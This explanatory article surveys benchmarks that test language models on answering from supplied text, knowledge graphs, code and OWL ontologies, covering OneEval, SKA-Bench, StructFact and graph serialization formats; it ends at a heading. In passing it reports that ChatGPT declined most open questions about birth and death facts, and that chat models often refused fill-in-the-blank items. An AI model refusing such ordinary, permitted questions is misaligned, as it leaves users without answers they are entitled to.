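# Testing language models on questions answered from text, knowledge graphs, code and ontologies

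## What it means to answer from a supplied source

Question answering is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system answers questions asked in ordinary language. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more text, can often do this when given only the question. In many uses, though, the answer has to come from particular material, such as a hospital's drug database or a company's own code. People usually put that material in the prompt, the text that the model receives, along with the question. The material may be prose, or it may be a knowledge graph, a program or an ontology, which are forms designed for computers to process. Researchers want to know whether models can use these forms as well as they use prose.

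### The task

OneEval is a benchmark of 4,019 test items that covers all four forms. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OneEval*, define its task with a short formula:

A = f(Q, S)

Here Q is the query, S is the knowledge source (the material in the prompt), f is the model and A is its answer. The query can be a question, a statement to check or a piece of code to complete, and the answer can be free text, true or false, a list of facts, or code. The formula's one condition is that A should be a valid derivation or inference from Q and S. An answer that meets it is grounded. A grounded answer can still be false, because the model may faithfully repeat an error in its source. If the model ignores the source and happens to be right, its answer is not grounded.

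### One set of facts in four forms

Take four invented statements. *The Brindle Atlas* is a novel, Quillmere Press published it, Quillmere Press has its offices in Varnholt, and every novel is a book. The first three concern particular things, while the last is a rule about classes, that is, about kinds of thing. As a passage, they might read like this:

> *The Brindle Atlas* is a novel. Quillmere Press, a firm with offices in Varnholt, brought it out. Every novel is a book.

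Anyone who knows English can use this, but they have to work out that "it" is the novel and that a question would call the firm that "brought it out" the publisher.

The same statements as triples:

```
(The Brindle Atlas, instance of, Novel)
(The Brindle Atlas, publisher, Quillmere Press)
(Quillmere Press, city, Varnholt)
(Novel, subclass of, Book)
```

A triple is one fact in the order subject, relation, object. A knowledge graph is a set of such facts, called a graph because each named thing can be drawn as a point and each relation as an arrow between two points. In Chen and colleagues' definition, the object may also be a literal, which is a plain value such as a date. To find the city of the book's publisher, a reader follows one arrow from *The Brindle Atlas* to Quillmere Press and a second from there to Varnholt. Each arrow is a hop, and the two triples together are the answer path.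 The other two triples are distractors for this question, meaning they are true but not needed to answer it.

The triples no longer contain the pronoun, and each relation has a fixed name. The reader still has to join the facts, and in a prompt with two hundred triples, the two that matter may be far apart. "Subclass of", in the last line, is a label like "publisher", and the reader has to know the convention that everything in the first class also belongs to the second, because the list doesn't state it. A graph also has no inherent order, so whoever puts one into a prompt has to choose an order, punctuation and a way of writing names. This way of turning a structure into text is called its serialization.

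In Python, a common programming language, the facts could look like this:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass
class Publisher:
    name: str
    city: str

@dataclass
class Book:
    title: str
    publisher: Publisher

class Novel(Book):
    pass

quillmere = Publisher("Quillmere Press", "Varnholt")
atlas = Novel("The Brindle Atlas", quillmere)
```

The line `class Novel(Book)` states the rule that every novel is a book, so Python treats `atlas` as a `Book`. The two hops become the expression `atlas.publisher.city`. A reader who cannot run the program has to match the values in the last two lines, in order, to the fields listed above them. The code also differs slightly in content from the triples. Varnholt is now only a string, which cannot link to anything else, and each book can have only one publisher, which none of the original statements implied.

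An ontology is a formal description of a domain's classes and relations, with axioms that fix what follows from what. In the notation of OWL, the standard ontology language of the web, the example becomes:

```
SubClassOf(Novel Book)
ClassAssertion(Novel TheBrindleAtlas)
ObjectPropertyAssertion(publisher TheBrindleAtlas QuillmerePress)
ObjectPropertyAssertion(city QuillmerePress Varnholt)
```

These OWL axioms look like the list of triples in a different order, and three of the four lines add almost nothing to it. The first line differs because `SubClassOf` has an exact meaning in the OWL standard. It follows with certainty that *The Brindle Atlas* is a book, although no line states it, but the reader has to know the standard to derive this. OWL also leaves open whatever the axioms do not settle. These axioms neither assert nor rule out a second publisher, whereas someone reading the Python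 would probably conclude that there is only one.

"Follows from the source" means something different for each form. For the passage, it means roughly that a careful reader would agree with the answer. For the triples, it usually means that a path of arrows leads to the answer. For the code, it means that running it gives the answer, and for the ontology, it means that the answer holds in every situation in which the axioms hold. Chen and colleagues use one formula for all of these. They define a logic source as a set of classes, properties and axioms, which describes an ontology, but the one logic dataset in OneEval requires an answer set (a self-consistent set of conclusions that a logic program supports).

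### Remembering, finding and querying

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from training without any source. It is held in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the example used a famous novel, a model might name the publisher's city without using the triples, so a correct answer would not be evidence that it had read them. Some recall is unavoidable, since a model needs to know English, Python or the meaning of `SubClassOf` to use any of the four versions. The task permits this knowledge but not recall of the facts themselves.

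OneEval does not follow this rule everywhere. In two of the printed prompts, Chen and colleagues instruct the model, in Chinese, to answer from both the list of triples and its own background knowledge. Another printed example pairs an instruction to answer from the document with a passage that names Electronic Arts as developer of the video game *Pokémon Legends: Z-A*. The reference answer is Game Freak, the real developer, which the passage never mentions. By the benchmark's own definition, the grounded answer is Electronic Arts, but a model that gives it scores zero. The example comes from a dataset with deliberately falsified passages, built to test whether models notice misinformation. That is reasonable to test, but it rewards the model for distrusting S.

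Finding the source is also a separate skill. Chen and colleagues state that OneEval does not measure retrieval, the search for relevant material. One standard procedure picks the fragments most similar to the query, and every model receives the same ones. Much recent work on mixed sources does test retrieval. *LakeQA* (2026) requires agents, models that act in many steps, to find their evidence among about 40 million files. To answer the 857 questions in *HETERQA* (2026), a model must find business records that meet conditions spread across tables, text, images, maps and knowledge graphs. A low score on either benchmark could come from poor searching or poor reading.

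A model can also leave the source in a database and query it. If Quillmere Press had three hundred books, a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs of this kind, could count them, and the model would only have to write the query. With three hundred triples in the prompt, the model has to do the counting itself. In *Beyond Boundaries*, Lehmann, Bhandiwad and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 six tools for searching Wikipedia and querying Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. On 200 questions from a mixed-source benchmark, human checkers accepted 91.1% of its answers, compared with 80.7% for GPT-4 alone. It made about five tool calls per question on average across the benchmarks tested. Anyone building a product may well prefer tools, but a supplied-source test measures only how well the model reads the source in its prompt.

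### From hybrid systems to long prompts

Researchers combined text with structured data long before a model could take either in a prompt. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, pooled candidate answers from many specialised components and ranked them. As public knowledge graphs grew, the field split into two groups whose methods did not work on each other's material. One group translated each question into a formal query over a graph, and the other built a retriever to select passages of text and a reader to extract an answer from them.

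Attempts to rejoin the two generally used either late or early fusion. In late fusion, separate systems answer from each source and a final step merges the results, so evidence from one source cannot guide the search in the other. Early fusion first converts everything into one format. *Open Domain Question Answering Using Early Fusion of Knowledge Bases and Text* (2018) reports better results from early fusion when text had to fill the gaps in an incomplete graph. Lehmann and colleagues point out that a common format keeps only what all the sources share. Either prose loses some of its flexibility, or the graph's data can no longer be sorted and counted.

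The choice of format was an open question, and two systems took opposite approaches. *UniK-QA* (Oğuz, Chen and colleagues, 2020) turned everything into text. It serialized a triple by writing its subject, relation and object in order, and added clauses for facts with more than two parties, as in "Star Wars Episode I cast member Natalie Portman, and character role Padmé Amidala". Its reader took 100 passages of at most 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). On a standard set of graph questions, this method answered 79.1% correctly, about 11 points above earlier graph-based systems under the same conditions.

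Pramanik, Alabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIQORN*, did the reverse and turned text into triples. For a question such as "director of the western for which Leo won an Oscar", their program gathers relevant facts from Wikidata and snippets from the web, extracts triples from the snippets, and joins everything into one small graph. It marks the points that match phrases in the question and searches for the trees of links that connect them with the lowest total weight, where a link weighs less the more relevant its evidence is. Things on these trees are candidate answers, and the program chooses the one that appears on the most trees.

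On 4,921 complex questions with both text and a knowledge graph available, UNIQORN's top answer was right 32.4% of the time, against 14.1% for UniK-QA. From text alone, UNIQORN was right 10.5% of the time, about half the 21.2% of the best system designed for text. Pramanik and colleagues attribute part of this gap to extraction, which can lose the answer before the search begins. The questions also came from a benchmark made for knowledge graphs, which probably favoured the graph method. The results show that converting a source can destroy information that the question needs, but they cannot show that triples are the better form for complex questions, because UNIQORN and UniK-QA differ in much more than format.

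By 2023, the reader was a general language model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote 940 questions for *DIVKNOWQA*, each requiring one fact from text and one from Wikidata. One question is how many awards the first person to walk on the moon has received. A passage identifies Neil Armstrong, and Wikidata lists his 26 awards. To keep systems from answering from text alone, they used only Wikidata triples whose answer a system was unlikely to find on the subject's Wikipedia page. They then tested gpt-3.5-turbo with different amounts of help and scored it by exact match, which gives credit only when the answer is identical to the reference answer.

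| What the model had to work with | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| The question only | 30.2 |
| Material from Zhao and colleagues' own retrieval system | 32.1 |
| The correct text passages | 26.8 |
| The correct triples | 38.1 |
| Both the correct passages and the correct triples | 48.7 |

The first row measures memory, the second measures finding and reading together, and the last measures something close to reading alone. Retrieval adds only two points to the memory score, but it changes which questions the model gets right. About half of the questions it answered correctly with retrieval were ones it had missed from memory. Part of the memory score may also reflect guessing, since 38% of the questions are yes-or-no and tossing a coin on those would earn about 19 points. The last row is the most relevant to the task defined above. Even with all the evidence supplied, the model failed to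 match the reference answer on more than half of the questions. Exact match is a strict measure and gpt-3.5-turbo is an old model, so the figure does not indicate how well current models perform, but it shows that reading can fail even when the right evidence has been found.

Zhao and colleagues also had to rank what they retrieved and discard the lowest-ranked results, because the model's prompt could not hold everything. That limit was already rising. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes models that take more than 200,000 tokens, enough for an entire long document. It argues for keeping retrieval because it is faster and lets users easily check an answer against a short extract.

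Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) then removed the search step in *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?*, putting entire document collections and databases into the prompt as text. They suggested that knowledge graphs could be handled the same way. With prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched a specialised retriever at finding the right passages (0.77 against 0.76). On questions that required combining rows of a database, it fell well short of a specialised system that wrote formal queries (0.38 against 0.65).

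Prompts of a million tokens are now ordinary. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that figure for the model Anthropic released in November 2026. That is about 2,500 pages, since Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. A manual, a modest codebase or a small ontology fits in full, but a large knowledge graph still does not. One of the graphs behind OneEval holds 785,553 triples about people and would need nearly eight million tokens even at ten tokens per triple, so somebody still has to choose which part to include in the prompt.

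## Choosing the sources and the form of the question

Before writing any prompts, a test designer has to decide whether each item should use one kind of source or several, and what the model should do with the source, such as answer a question, judge a statement or write code. Both choices affect how hard the items are and what a score on them means.

### One kind of source per item

Most benchmarks draw on a single kind of source, and according to *HETERQA* only a very few recent ones combine two or three. OneEval covers four kinds, but nearly always one at a time. Chen and colleagues sampled its 4,019 items from 11 datasets:

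| Source | Dataset | Items | Language | Input | Output | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | BioTextQA | 210 | English | Question | Answer | F1 |
| Text | MatTextQA | 210 | English | Question | Answer | F1 |
| Text | ChineseLawFact | 800 | Chinese | Description | True or false | Accuracy |
| Text | AttributionNLI | 210 | English | Question | Answer | F1 |
| Text | KCQAD | 500 | English | Question | Answer | F1 |
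| Graph | PharmKGQA | 210 | English | Question | Answer | F1 |
| Graph | AffairQA | 200 | Chinese | Question | Answer | Accuracy |
| Graph | PeopleRelQA | 200 | Chinese | Question | Answer | F1 |
| Graph | ReportFixer | 200 | Chinese | Description | Triple | F1 |
| Code | VersiCode | 739 | English | Code | Code | ISM@1 |
| Logic | SymTex-ASC | 540 | English | Statement | Code | Exact match |

F1 gives partial credit to an answer that overlaps with the reference, while accuracy and exact match give none. ISM@1 compares the model's code with reference code.

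Text supplies five of the eleven datasets and 1,930 of the items, nearly half. Graphs supply four datasets and 810 items, and code and logic supply one dataset each. A model's overall score is its average over the datasets, so text accounts for five elevenths of the score and logic for one eleventh, or about nine points out of 100.

A source with only one dataset is also tested on only one task. In VersiCode the model writes Python for a particular version of a library, and in SymTex-ASC it computes an answer set. OneEval has no item in which a model reads a program and answers an ordinary question about it, or decides whether a single statement follows from an ontology. Language also varies with the source. Three of the four graph datasets are in Chinese, while four of the five text datasets are in English. These differences in task and language make it harder to interpret OneEval's main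 finding, that models score lower on graphs and logic than on text.

Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues mention 15 public datasets and five types of source, but they define only four types and describe only 11 datasets. Their list of the five types includes an unexplained T, which may stand for tables. The sample sizes in the table do add up to 4,019, so the table is probably accurate, and the other figures may be left over from an earlier plan.

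Language models wrote many of the questions. For BioTextQA and MatTextQA, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions from the text of biology and materials science papers, then check that each question made sense and that the text contained the answer. This check can miss errors. In the MatTextQA item they print, the passage reports 100% accuracy at telling phases of ice apart, and 100% is one of the four options, but the listed answer is 85%.

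For PeopleRelQA, the designers started from a graph of facts about people. They chose three patterns of links, searched the graph for every path that fitted one, and put the names into question templates, which another model reworded. Depending on the pattern, a question asks what is at the end of a chain of links, whether a given chain holds, or where two chains meet. With this method, the designers know the answer path before they word the question.

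### Several kinds of source in one item

Many real questions need more than one kind of source, and a test that uses one at a time cannot show whether a model can combine them. The hard part is writing items that each require all of their sources. An item that can be answered from the text alone tests only the use of text, even if the prompt also includes triples from a knowledge graph.

*SKA-Bench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) contains 921 items in four groups. Two groups use a graph or a table alone, and the other two add text. The questions came from existing datasets, and three experts marked the triples, rows or passages that each answer requires. Everything else counts as noise, which testers can add in chosen amounts. More noise generally lowered scores.

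| Source | Items | Needed for the answer (average) | Noise available (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 233 | 4.3 triples | 4,541 triples |
| Table | 295 | 3.4 rows | 1,522 rows |
| Graph and text | 195 | 2.5 triples and 1.9 passages | 417 triples and 80 passages |
| Table and text | 198 | 1.2 rows and 1.3 passages | 1,145 rows and 662 passages |

In the mixed groups, the experts had to rewrite or remove any question that used only one kind of source. One remaining question is about the number of goals scored by an athlete, who is described only as having begun his management career as player-manager of Middlesbrough in 1994. A text passage shows that he is Bryan Robson, and his row in the table lists 46 goals. The table has no column on management, so a model cannot pick the right row without the text.

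In another, less clear-cut item, the question is which skin disease a person with nail dystrophy and chemosis (a swelling on the surface of the eye) might have. Two triples link these symptoms to toxic epidermal necrolysis, and a passage describes the condition as a skin disease. If no other disease in the prompt has both symptoms, the triples are enough to answer the question without the passage.

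After each round of marking, Liu and colleagues used a language model to check whether the marked evidence was enough to derive the answer, and they repeated the process until more than 95% of the items passed. This tests whether the evidence is sufficient, but not whether each source is necessary. To test that, a designer would have to remove one source at a time and check whether the question can still be answered from the rest.

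Chaining altered facts across sources can make every source necessary. *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 10,130 questions, each with a table, a passage and a knowledge graph. In its example, the table gives London as the capital of France, "USA" replaces "United Kingdom" in the passage about London, and the graph contains an altered fact about the USA. A question that starts from France needs all three sources, because each one supplies the name to look up in the next. A model that relies on facts about France learned in training will go wrong at the first step. The drawback is that every chain runs in the same order, from table to text to graph.

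Designs like these also differ in how much human work they need. SKA-Bench's experts spent a median of about four to seven minutes per question, depending on the group. According to *SPARTA* (2026), earlier benchmarks that combine tables and text have a narrow range of shallow questions because people had to annotate them by hand.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, automated almost the whole process for HybridRAG-Bench. Their program collects recent scientific papers on a topic, and a language model extracts a knowledge graph from them. The program then picks a path through the graph and gathers the passages that support each point and link on it. From the path and the passages together, a model writes a question and its answer, and a further check discards questions that this evidence cannot answer. The result is 2,869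 questions on artificial intelligence, governance and bioinformatics, in six types:

| Type | Items | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 751 | Follow one link |
| Single-hop with conditions | 460 | Follow one link within a limit found in the text, such as a year |
| Multi-hop | 509 | Follow two or more links without being told what lies between |
| Difficult multi-hop | 454 | Do the same through things that have very many links |
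| Counterfactual | 346 | Explain what would change if one fact were different |
| Open-ended | 349 | Explain or summarise using several pieces of evidence |

Three people checked 100 questions from each field. They judged 96% of the questions answerable and 92% of the reference answers correct, which is good for a largely automatic method.

It is less certain that the questions need both sources. Lin and colleagues write that neither the graph nor the documents alone can answer them, but a model extracted the graph from those same documents, so they should contain everything in it. Some of the results support this doubt. On the artificial intelligence questions, Qwen3-VL got 74.2% right with a method that used only the papers' text, and 62.8% with the best method that also had the ready-made graph. With DeepSeek V3.2 the order reversed, at 70.9% with text alone and 75.7% with the graph. The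 graph may make the facts easier to find, but that would not make it necessary.

More fundamentally, the counterfactual questions are a poor test of whether a model can use a source. On those about artificial intelligence, Qwen2.5-72B answered 87.0% correctly when it reasoned step by step with no source, but only 48.5% when given retrieved passages. Lin and colleagues conclude that these questions mainly test reasoning and the handling of uncertainty. They also designed the reference answers to be cautious, so a sensible general reply may often be enough.

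### Sorting questions by what makes them hard

A designer can also classify questions by the work they require. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Factual Knowledge in Structured Data with Large Language Models*, did this for StructFact, a set of 8,340 questions about tables, lists and sentences from Wikipedia. Twelve students assigned each question to one of five tasks:

| Task | Items | What it involves |
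|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic calculation | 2,019 | Finding, comparing or computing numbers |
| Spatiotemporal cognition | 3,160 | Interpreting dates, periods and places |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 1,530 | Joining facts from separate tables, lists or pages |
| Composition understanding | 134 | Coping with missing values, vague entries or headings that span columns |
| Combining structured and unstructured | 1,497 | Using captions, other text or general knowledge along with the data |

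Scoring each task separately can show why a model fails, which a single score for "tables" cannot. The groups vary widely in size, and the score on composition understanding, which has 134 items, has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The last task also deliberately tests memory as well as reading. In one example, the model has to find the likely cause of an allergy from a shopping receipt, which requires knowing about nut proteins.

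Huang and colleagues put every item into yes-or-no form, with "not sure enough" as a third answer when the evidence is insufficient. For example, "Which country received 0 gold medals in the Los Angeles 1984 Olympics?" became a question about whether Colombia was one of the countries without a gold medal. This makes the answer easy to score, but it also makes the task easier, because the model only has to check Colombia's row in the medal table instead of searching the table for a country that fits.

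The correct answer is "yes" for 5,199 items, "no" for 2,881 and "not sure enough" for 260, so a program that always answered "yes" would be right 62.3% of the time. Huang and colleagues report a best accuracy of 63.4% across ten models and four ways of prompting. They also report a weighted F1 score, which penalises a model for ignoring the rarer answers. Always answering "yes" would score about 48, and the best model, GPT-4-turbo, scored 64.6. The models were therefore using the evidence to some extent, although accuracy alone would hardly show it.

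### The form of the question

OneEval's table lists the form of each input as a question, a statement, a description or code, but these labels are loose. The table lists BioTextQA as a plain question with a plain answer, but the printed prompt offers four options, so a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time. VersiCode's "code" is an English description of what a program should do, with the name and version of a library, and SymTex-ASC's "statement" is an entire logic program.

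The effect of the form is easiest to see when the fact stays the same. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, turned each triple of a knowledge graph into several questions. Their method would turn (The Brindle Atlas, publisher, Quillmere Press) into these:

| Form | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | The publisher of *The Brindle Atlas* is Quillmere Press. | True |
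| Fill in the blank | The publisher of *The Brindle Atlas* is ____. | Quillmere Press |
| Wh-question | Which company published *The Brindle Atlas*? | Quillmere Press |

The true-or-false form is the easiest to score and usually the easiest to answer. The statement already contains the answer, so the model only has to look for a triple that matches it. Guessing is also right half the time if true and false statements are equally common. On longer paths, the form can also let the model skip steps. For example, if the statement is "The publisher of *The Brindle Atlas* has its offices in Varnholt" and Varnholt is the only city in the prompt, a model may guess "true" without working out who the publisher is.

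Fill-in-the-blank questions are easy to produce, because one template for each relation covers every triple that uses it. They also repeat the relation's name, which helps the model find the right triple. But Luo and colleagues found that nearly all the chat models they tested struggled with this form, often declining to answer or repeating the marker for the blank.

A wh-question is closest to what people ask. The model has to connect "published" with "publisher", and the scorer has to accept different wordings of the right answer. This form is also much more demanding when a relation has many objects, because "Which books has Quillmere Press published?" requires every title, while a statement about one book requires only one match.

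Luo and colleagues tested memory, and their main tests put no source in the prompt. Their results still indicate how much the form of the question can matter. These are the shares of all questions that ChatGPT answered correctly on two sets of facts. Google-RE covers dates and places of birth and places of death, and T-REx covers 46 relations.

| Form | Google-RE (%) | T-REx (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 56.3 | 82.5 |
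| Wh-question with four options | 42.8 | 87.1 |
| Wh-question without options | 2.0 | 51.9 |
| Fill in the blank without options | 1.4 | 43.0 |

The facts within each column are essentially the same, but the scores differ by as much as 55 points on Google-RE and 44 on T-REx. Refusals explain much of the drop on Google-RE, where ChatGPT declined to answer about nine in ten of the wh-questions without options. The gaps would probably be smaller if the prompt included a source, since the model could look up the answer. Even so, using true-or-false statements for one source and open questions for another is likely to produce a difference in scores that is unrelated to the sources.

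### Making statements false

On T-REx, ChatGPT did better with four options than with true-or-false statements, even though guessing is less likely to succeed with four options. ChatGPT probably did better because Luo and colleagues chose the wrong options by picking other entities (named things) at random. They also made the false statements by replacing the object of a true triple with a random wrong entity, and used equal numbers of true and false statements.

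A random swap could produce "The publisher of *The Brindle Atlas* is Varnholt", which a reader can reject without any source because Varnholt is a city. T-REx's relations range from capitals to political parties, so random options would often have been the wrong type. A better swap uses something of the same type, such as Ostrel House, another publisher. A model has to check the source to reject "The publisher of *The Brindle Atlas* is Ostrel House".

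A swapped statement can also be true. Books sometimes have two publishers, and a graph may list only one. Luo and colleagues assume that the graph is complete, which is reasonable for a list of triples, and the prompt can state this assumption. But OWL does not treat a missing statement as false, so the statement about Ostrel House is undetermined under the OWL axioms. A test that uses both triples and OWL could allow a third answer, as StructFact does. It could also add two axioms, one limiting each book to a single publisher and one stating that Quillmere Press and Ostrel House are different firms.

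Designers can also alter the source and ask the model to find the conflict. ReportFixer takes this approach and is the only dataset in OneEval in which every item combines two kinds of source. Chen and colleagues paired triples with passages from financial reports and used GPT-4o to introduce errors into the passages. Human experts then identified the triples that no longer agreed with the text. The model has to list those triples or reply that there are none. The printed item contains 13 figures about a district's finances, all of which match the passage, so a careful reader has to check every one before answering "none". Guessing is less useful here than with a single true-or-false statement, because the model has to name the triples in conflict.

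### Judging legal statements

The false statements in ChineseLawFact come from exam questions written by people. Chen and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from China's national judicial examination, split each into four claims, one for each option, and used the official explanations to label every claim as correct or incorrect. This produced 9,464 statements, of which OneEval uses 800. Examiners write wrong options to tempt law students, so the false statements are likely to be more convincing than those made by automatic swaps.

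In the printed example, a company sprays pesticide from a plane that flies low over a chicken farm. The farm loses 100,000 yuan because its chickens are underweight, and it sues the company, arguing that the plane frightened the birds and made them eat less. The model has to judge the statement that the company bears responsibility for the absence of a causal link, which presumably means that the company must prove there was none. The listed answer is "correct".

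The printed ChineseLawFact prompt describes the case and instructs the model to judge from its professional knowledge. It quotes no law, although Chen and colleagues write that they extracted legal provisions from the explanations to serve as context. If the other prompts are like this one, ChineseLawFact mainly tests whether a model remembers Chinese law and can apply it to a case. That would affect about 41% of OneEval's text items.

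### Judging whether a citation supports an answer

In AttributionNLI, the model has to judge how good the evidence in the prompt is. It receives a question, a proposed answer and a citation (a short passage offered as support), and chooses one of four labels. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the underlying benchmark of 161,174 items, of which OneEval uses 210.

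Hu and colleagues began with questions that have known answers in Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, and made many of them more complex by adding further conditions. For each question they took the triples that lead to the answer, edited them, and had ChatGPT write the result as prose. Suppose the question is where the publisher of *The Brindle Atlas* has its offices, and the proposed answer is Varnholt. The four labels would then arise like this:

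| Label | Change to the triples | Possible citation |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | None | Quillmere Press, which published *The Brindle Atlas*, has its offices in Varnholt. |
| Partially supportive | Delete one | Quillmere Press has its offices in Varnholt. |
| Contradictory | Replace the answer with something of the same type | Quillmere Press, which published *The Brindle Atlas*, has its offices in Pellin. |
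| Irrelevant | Use other facts about the same subject | The cover of *The Brindle Atlas* is by Ida Morrow, who studied in Pellin. |

Deleting facts from a citation makes the subtlest errors, because everything left in it is still true. OneEval's printed example asks which cheese made from camel's milk has the same texture as Affidelice au Chablis, and the proposed answer is Caravane. The citation states that both are soft cheeses but does not mention camels, so the correct label is "insufficient", OneEval's name for partial support. A model that has already learned that Caravane is made from camel's milk could easily miss the omission.

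Partial support was the hardest label for most of the larger models that Hu and colleagues tested. Without worked examples, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.77 on supportive citations and 0.46 on partially supportive ones. Models often labelled partial support as full support, especially when the citation and the answer shared keywords.

To check the automatic labels, people labelled 300 of the test items by hand. The models' scores under the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.97. The two sets therefore rank the models in nearly the same way, but the correlation does not measure how often the labels agree on individual items.

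A further experiment suggests that automatic editing leaves patterns that a model can learn. The small model Vicuna-13B, trained on the benchmark's own items, scored 0.93 overall on the benchmark's test set. It scored only 0.38 on 215 items from another benchmark, which people had labelled with the same four categories. Some of the drop must come from the change of material, since training it on a few items from the second benchmark raised the score to 0.52. But a model that had learned to judge evidence in general should have kept more of its advantage, so high scores on automatically edited statements may partly reflect familiarity with the editing.

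## Writing a knowledge graph into the prompt

To test a language model on a knowledge graph, a test designer has to turn the graph into text. One serialization of the same 200 triples can be five times as long as another, and some replace names with codes. When a model does badly on a graph, the serialization may be part of the reason.

### Five versions of the same triples

The simplest serialization is a list of the graph's edges, or links. The four triples about *The Brindle Atlas* are already in this form, with one per line, as in `(The Brindle Atlas, publisher, Quillmere Press)`.

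JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, can group the triples by subject:

```json
{
  "The Brindle Atlas": {
    "instance of": ["Novel"],
    "publisher": ["Quillmere Press"]
  },
  "Quillmere Press": { "city": ["Varnholt"] },
  "Novel": { "subclass of": ["Book"] }
}
```

YAML, a format common in settings files, groups them the same way but uses indentation instead of brackets:

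```yaml
The Brindle Atlas:
  instance of:
    - Novel
  publisher:
    - Quillmere Press
Quillmere Press:
  city:
    - Varnholt
Novel:
  subclass of:
    - Book
```

Turtle and JSON-LD are two ways of writing RDF, the standard data model for graphs on the web. RDF gives most things and every relation an identifier, which can be a code with the readable name attached as a label. This is Turtle with codes, without the opening lines that define `ex` and `rdfs`:

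```turtle
ex:R1 rdfs:label "instance of" .
ex:R2 rdfs:label "publisher" .
ex:R3 rdfs:label "city" .
ex:R4 rdfs:label "subclass of" .
ex:1 rdfs:label "The Brindle Atlas" ; ex:R1 ex:3 ; ex:R2 ex:2 .
ex:2 rdfs:label "Quillmere Press" ; ex:R3 ex:4 .
ex:3 rdfs:label "Novel" ; ex:R4 ex:5 .
ex:4 rdfs:label "Varnholt" .
ex:5 rdfs:label "Book" .
```

JSON-LD expresses the same content in JSON, again without the opening definitions:

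```json
{"@graph": [
  {"@id": "ex:R1", "label": "instance of"},
  {"@id": "ex:R2", "label": "publisher"},
  {"@id": "ex:R3", "label": "city"},
  {"@id": "ex:R4", "label": "subclass of"},
  {"@id": "ex:1", "label": "The Brindle Atlas",
   "ex:R1": [{"@id": "ex:3"}], "ex:R2": [{"@id": "ex:2"}]},
  {"@id": "ex:2", "label": "Quillmere Press", "ex:R3": [{"@id": "ex:4"}]},
  {"@id": "ex:3", "label": "Novel", "ex:R4": [{"@id": "ex:5"}]},
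  {"@id": "ex:4", "label": "Varnholt"},
  {"@id": "ex:5", "label": "Book"}
]}
```

The list of edges repeats the subject on every line, so each line makes sense alone. The other four formats name each subject once, followed by its outgoing links. In a long entry, the subject's name may be far from the fact needed to answer a question. None of the five formats groups incoming links. If twenty publishers had offices in Varnholt, a reader would have to search the whole text to find them all.

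The codes add further steps. To find the city of the book's publisher in the Turtle version, a reader has to learn that `ex:R2` means "publisher", follow it from `ex:1` to `ex:2`, learn that `ex:R3` means "city", follow it to `ex:4`, and look up the label of `ex:4`. Turtle does not require codes. A designer could write `ex:QuillmerePress ex:city ex:Varnholt`, which is nearly as readable as the list of edges. A comparison of coded Turtle with JSON that uses names therefore changes both the format and whether items are identified by codes or names.

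### Scores for the five formats

Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues (2025) compared these five formats in *KG-LLM-Bench*, using a graph of historical countries taken from Wikidata. For each question, they started from one or ten entities in the graph, collected the edges around them and cut the result to 200 edges. They generated 100 questions for each of five tasks and put every question to seven models in every format, for a total of 17,500 answers. They told the models to rely only on the graph and scored the answers by exact match.

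| Task | What the model has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Triple retrieval | Judge whether a given triple is in the graph | 0.86 |
| Counting by relation | Count a country's links of one type in one direction | 0.42 |
| Counting by neighbours | Count the things linked to a country that have an outgoing link of a given type | 0.44 |
| Most connected | Name the thing with the most incoming, outgoing or total links | 0.12 |
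| Shortest path | List the things on the shortest path between two others | 0.08 |

Half of the triples in the retrieval task are in the graph, so guessing would score 0.50. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, averaged 0.53 and was probably mostly guessing. Guessing is much less likely to succeed on the other tasks.

The formats compare as follows, averaged over the seven models:

| Format | Triple retrieval | Counting by relation | Counting by neighbours | Most connected | Shortest path | All tasks | Mean tokens per prompt |
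|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.907 | 0.481 | 0.529 | 0.123 | 0.053 | 0.419 | 4,505 |
| List of edges | 0.927 | 0.436 | 0.499 | 0.144 | 0.054 | 0.412 | 2,645 |
| YAML | 0.897 | 0.457 | 0.511 | 0.107 | 0.057 | 0.406 | 2,903 |
| Turtle | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.356 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.349 | 8,171 |
| JSON-LD | 0.786 | 0.376 | 0.323 | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.342 | 13,503 |

JSON had the highest average, but it led the list of edges by only about 25 answers out of 3,500, and its prompts were 70% longer. OneEval presents its graphs as lists of triples, which looks sensible given these figures.

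Turtle and JSON-LD scored six to eight points below the other three formats. Their prompts were also roughly two to five times as long and used codes like those above, so their syntax may not be the cause. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the encoding and the length both contributed, but their experiment does not separate the two.

The instructions in the printed sample prompts describe the list of edges as JSON and the JSON as a list of edges. This may be only a mistake in the appendix. If the models received the same instructions, the two best formats did well despite being described wrongly.

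### Why the best format depends on the task

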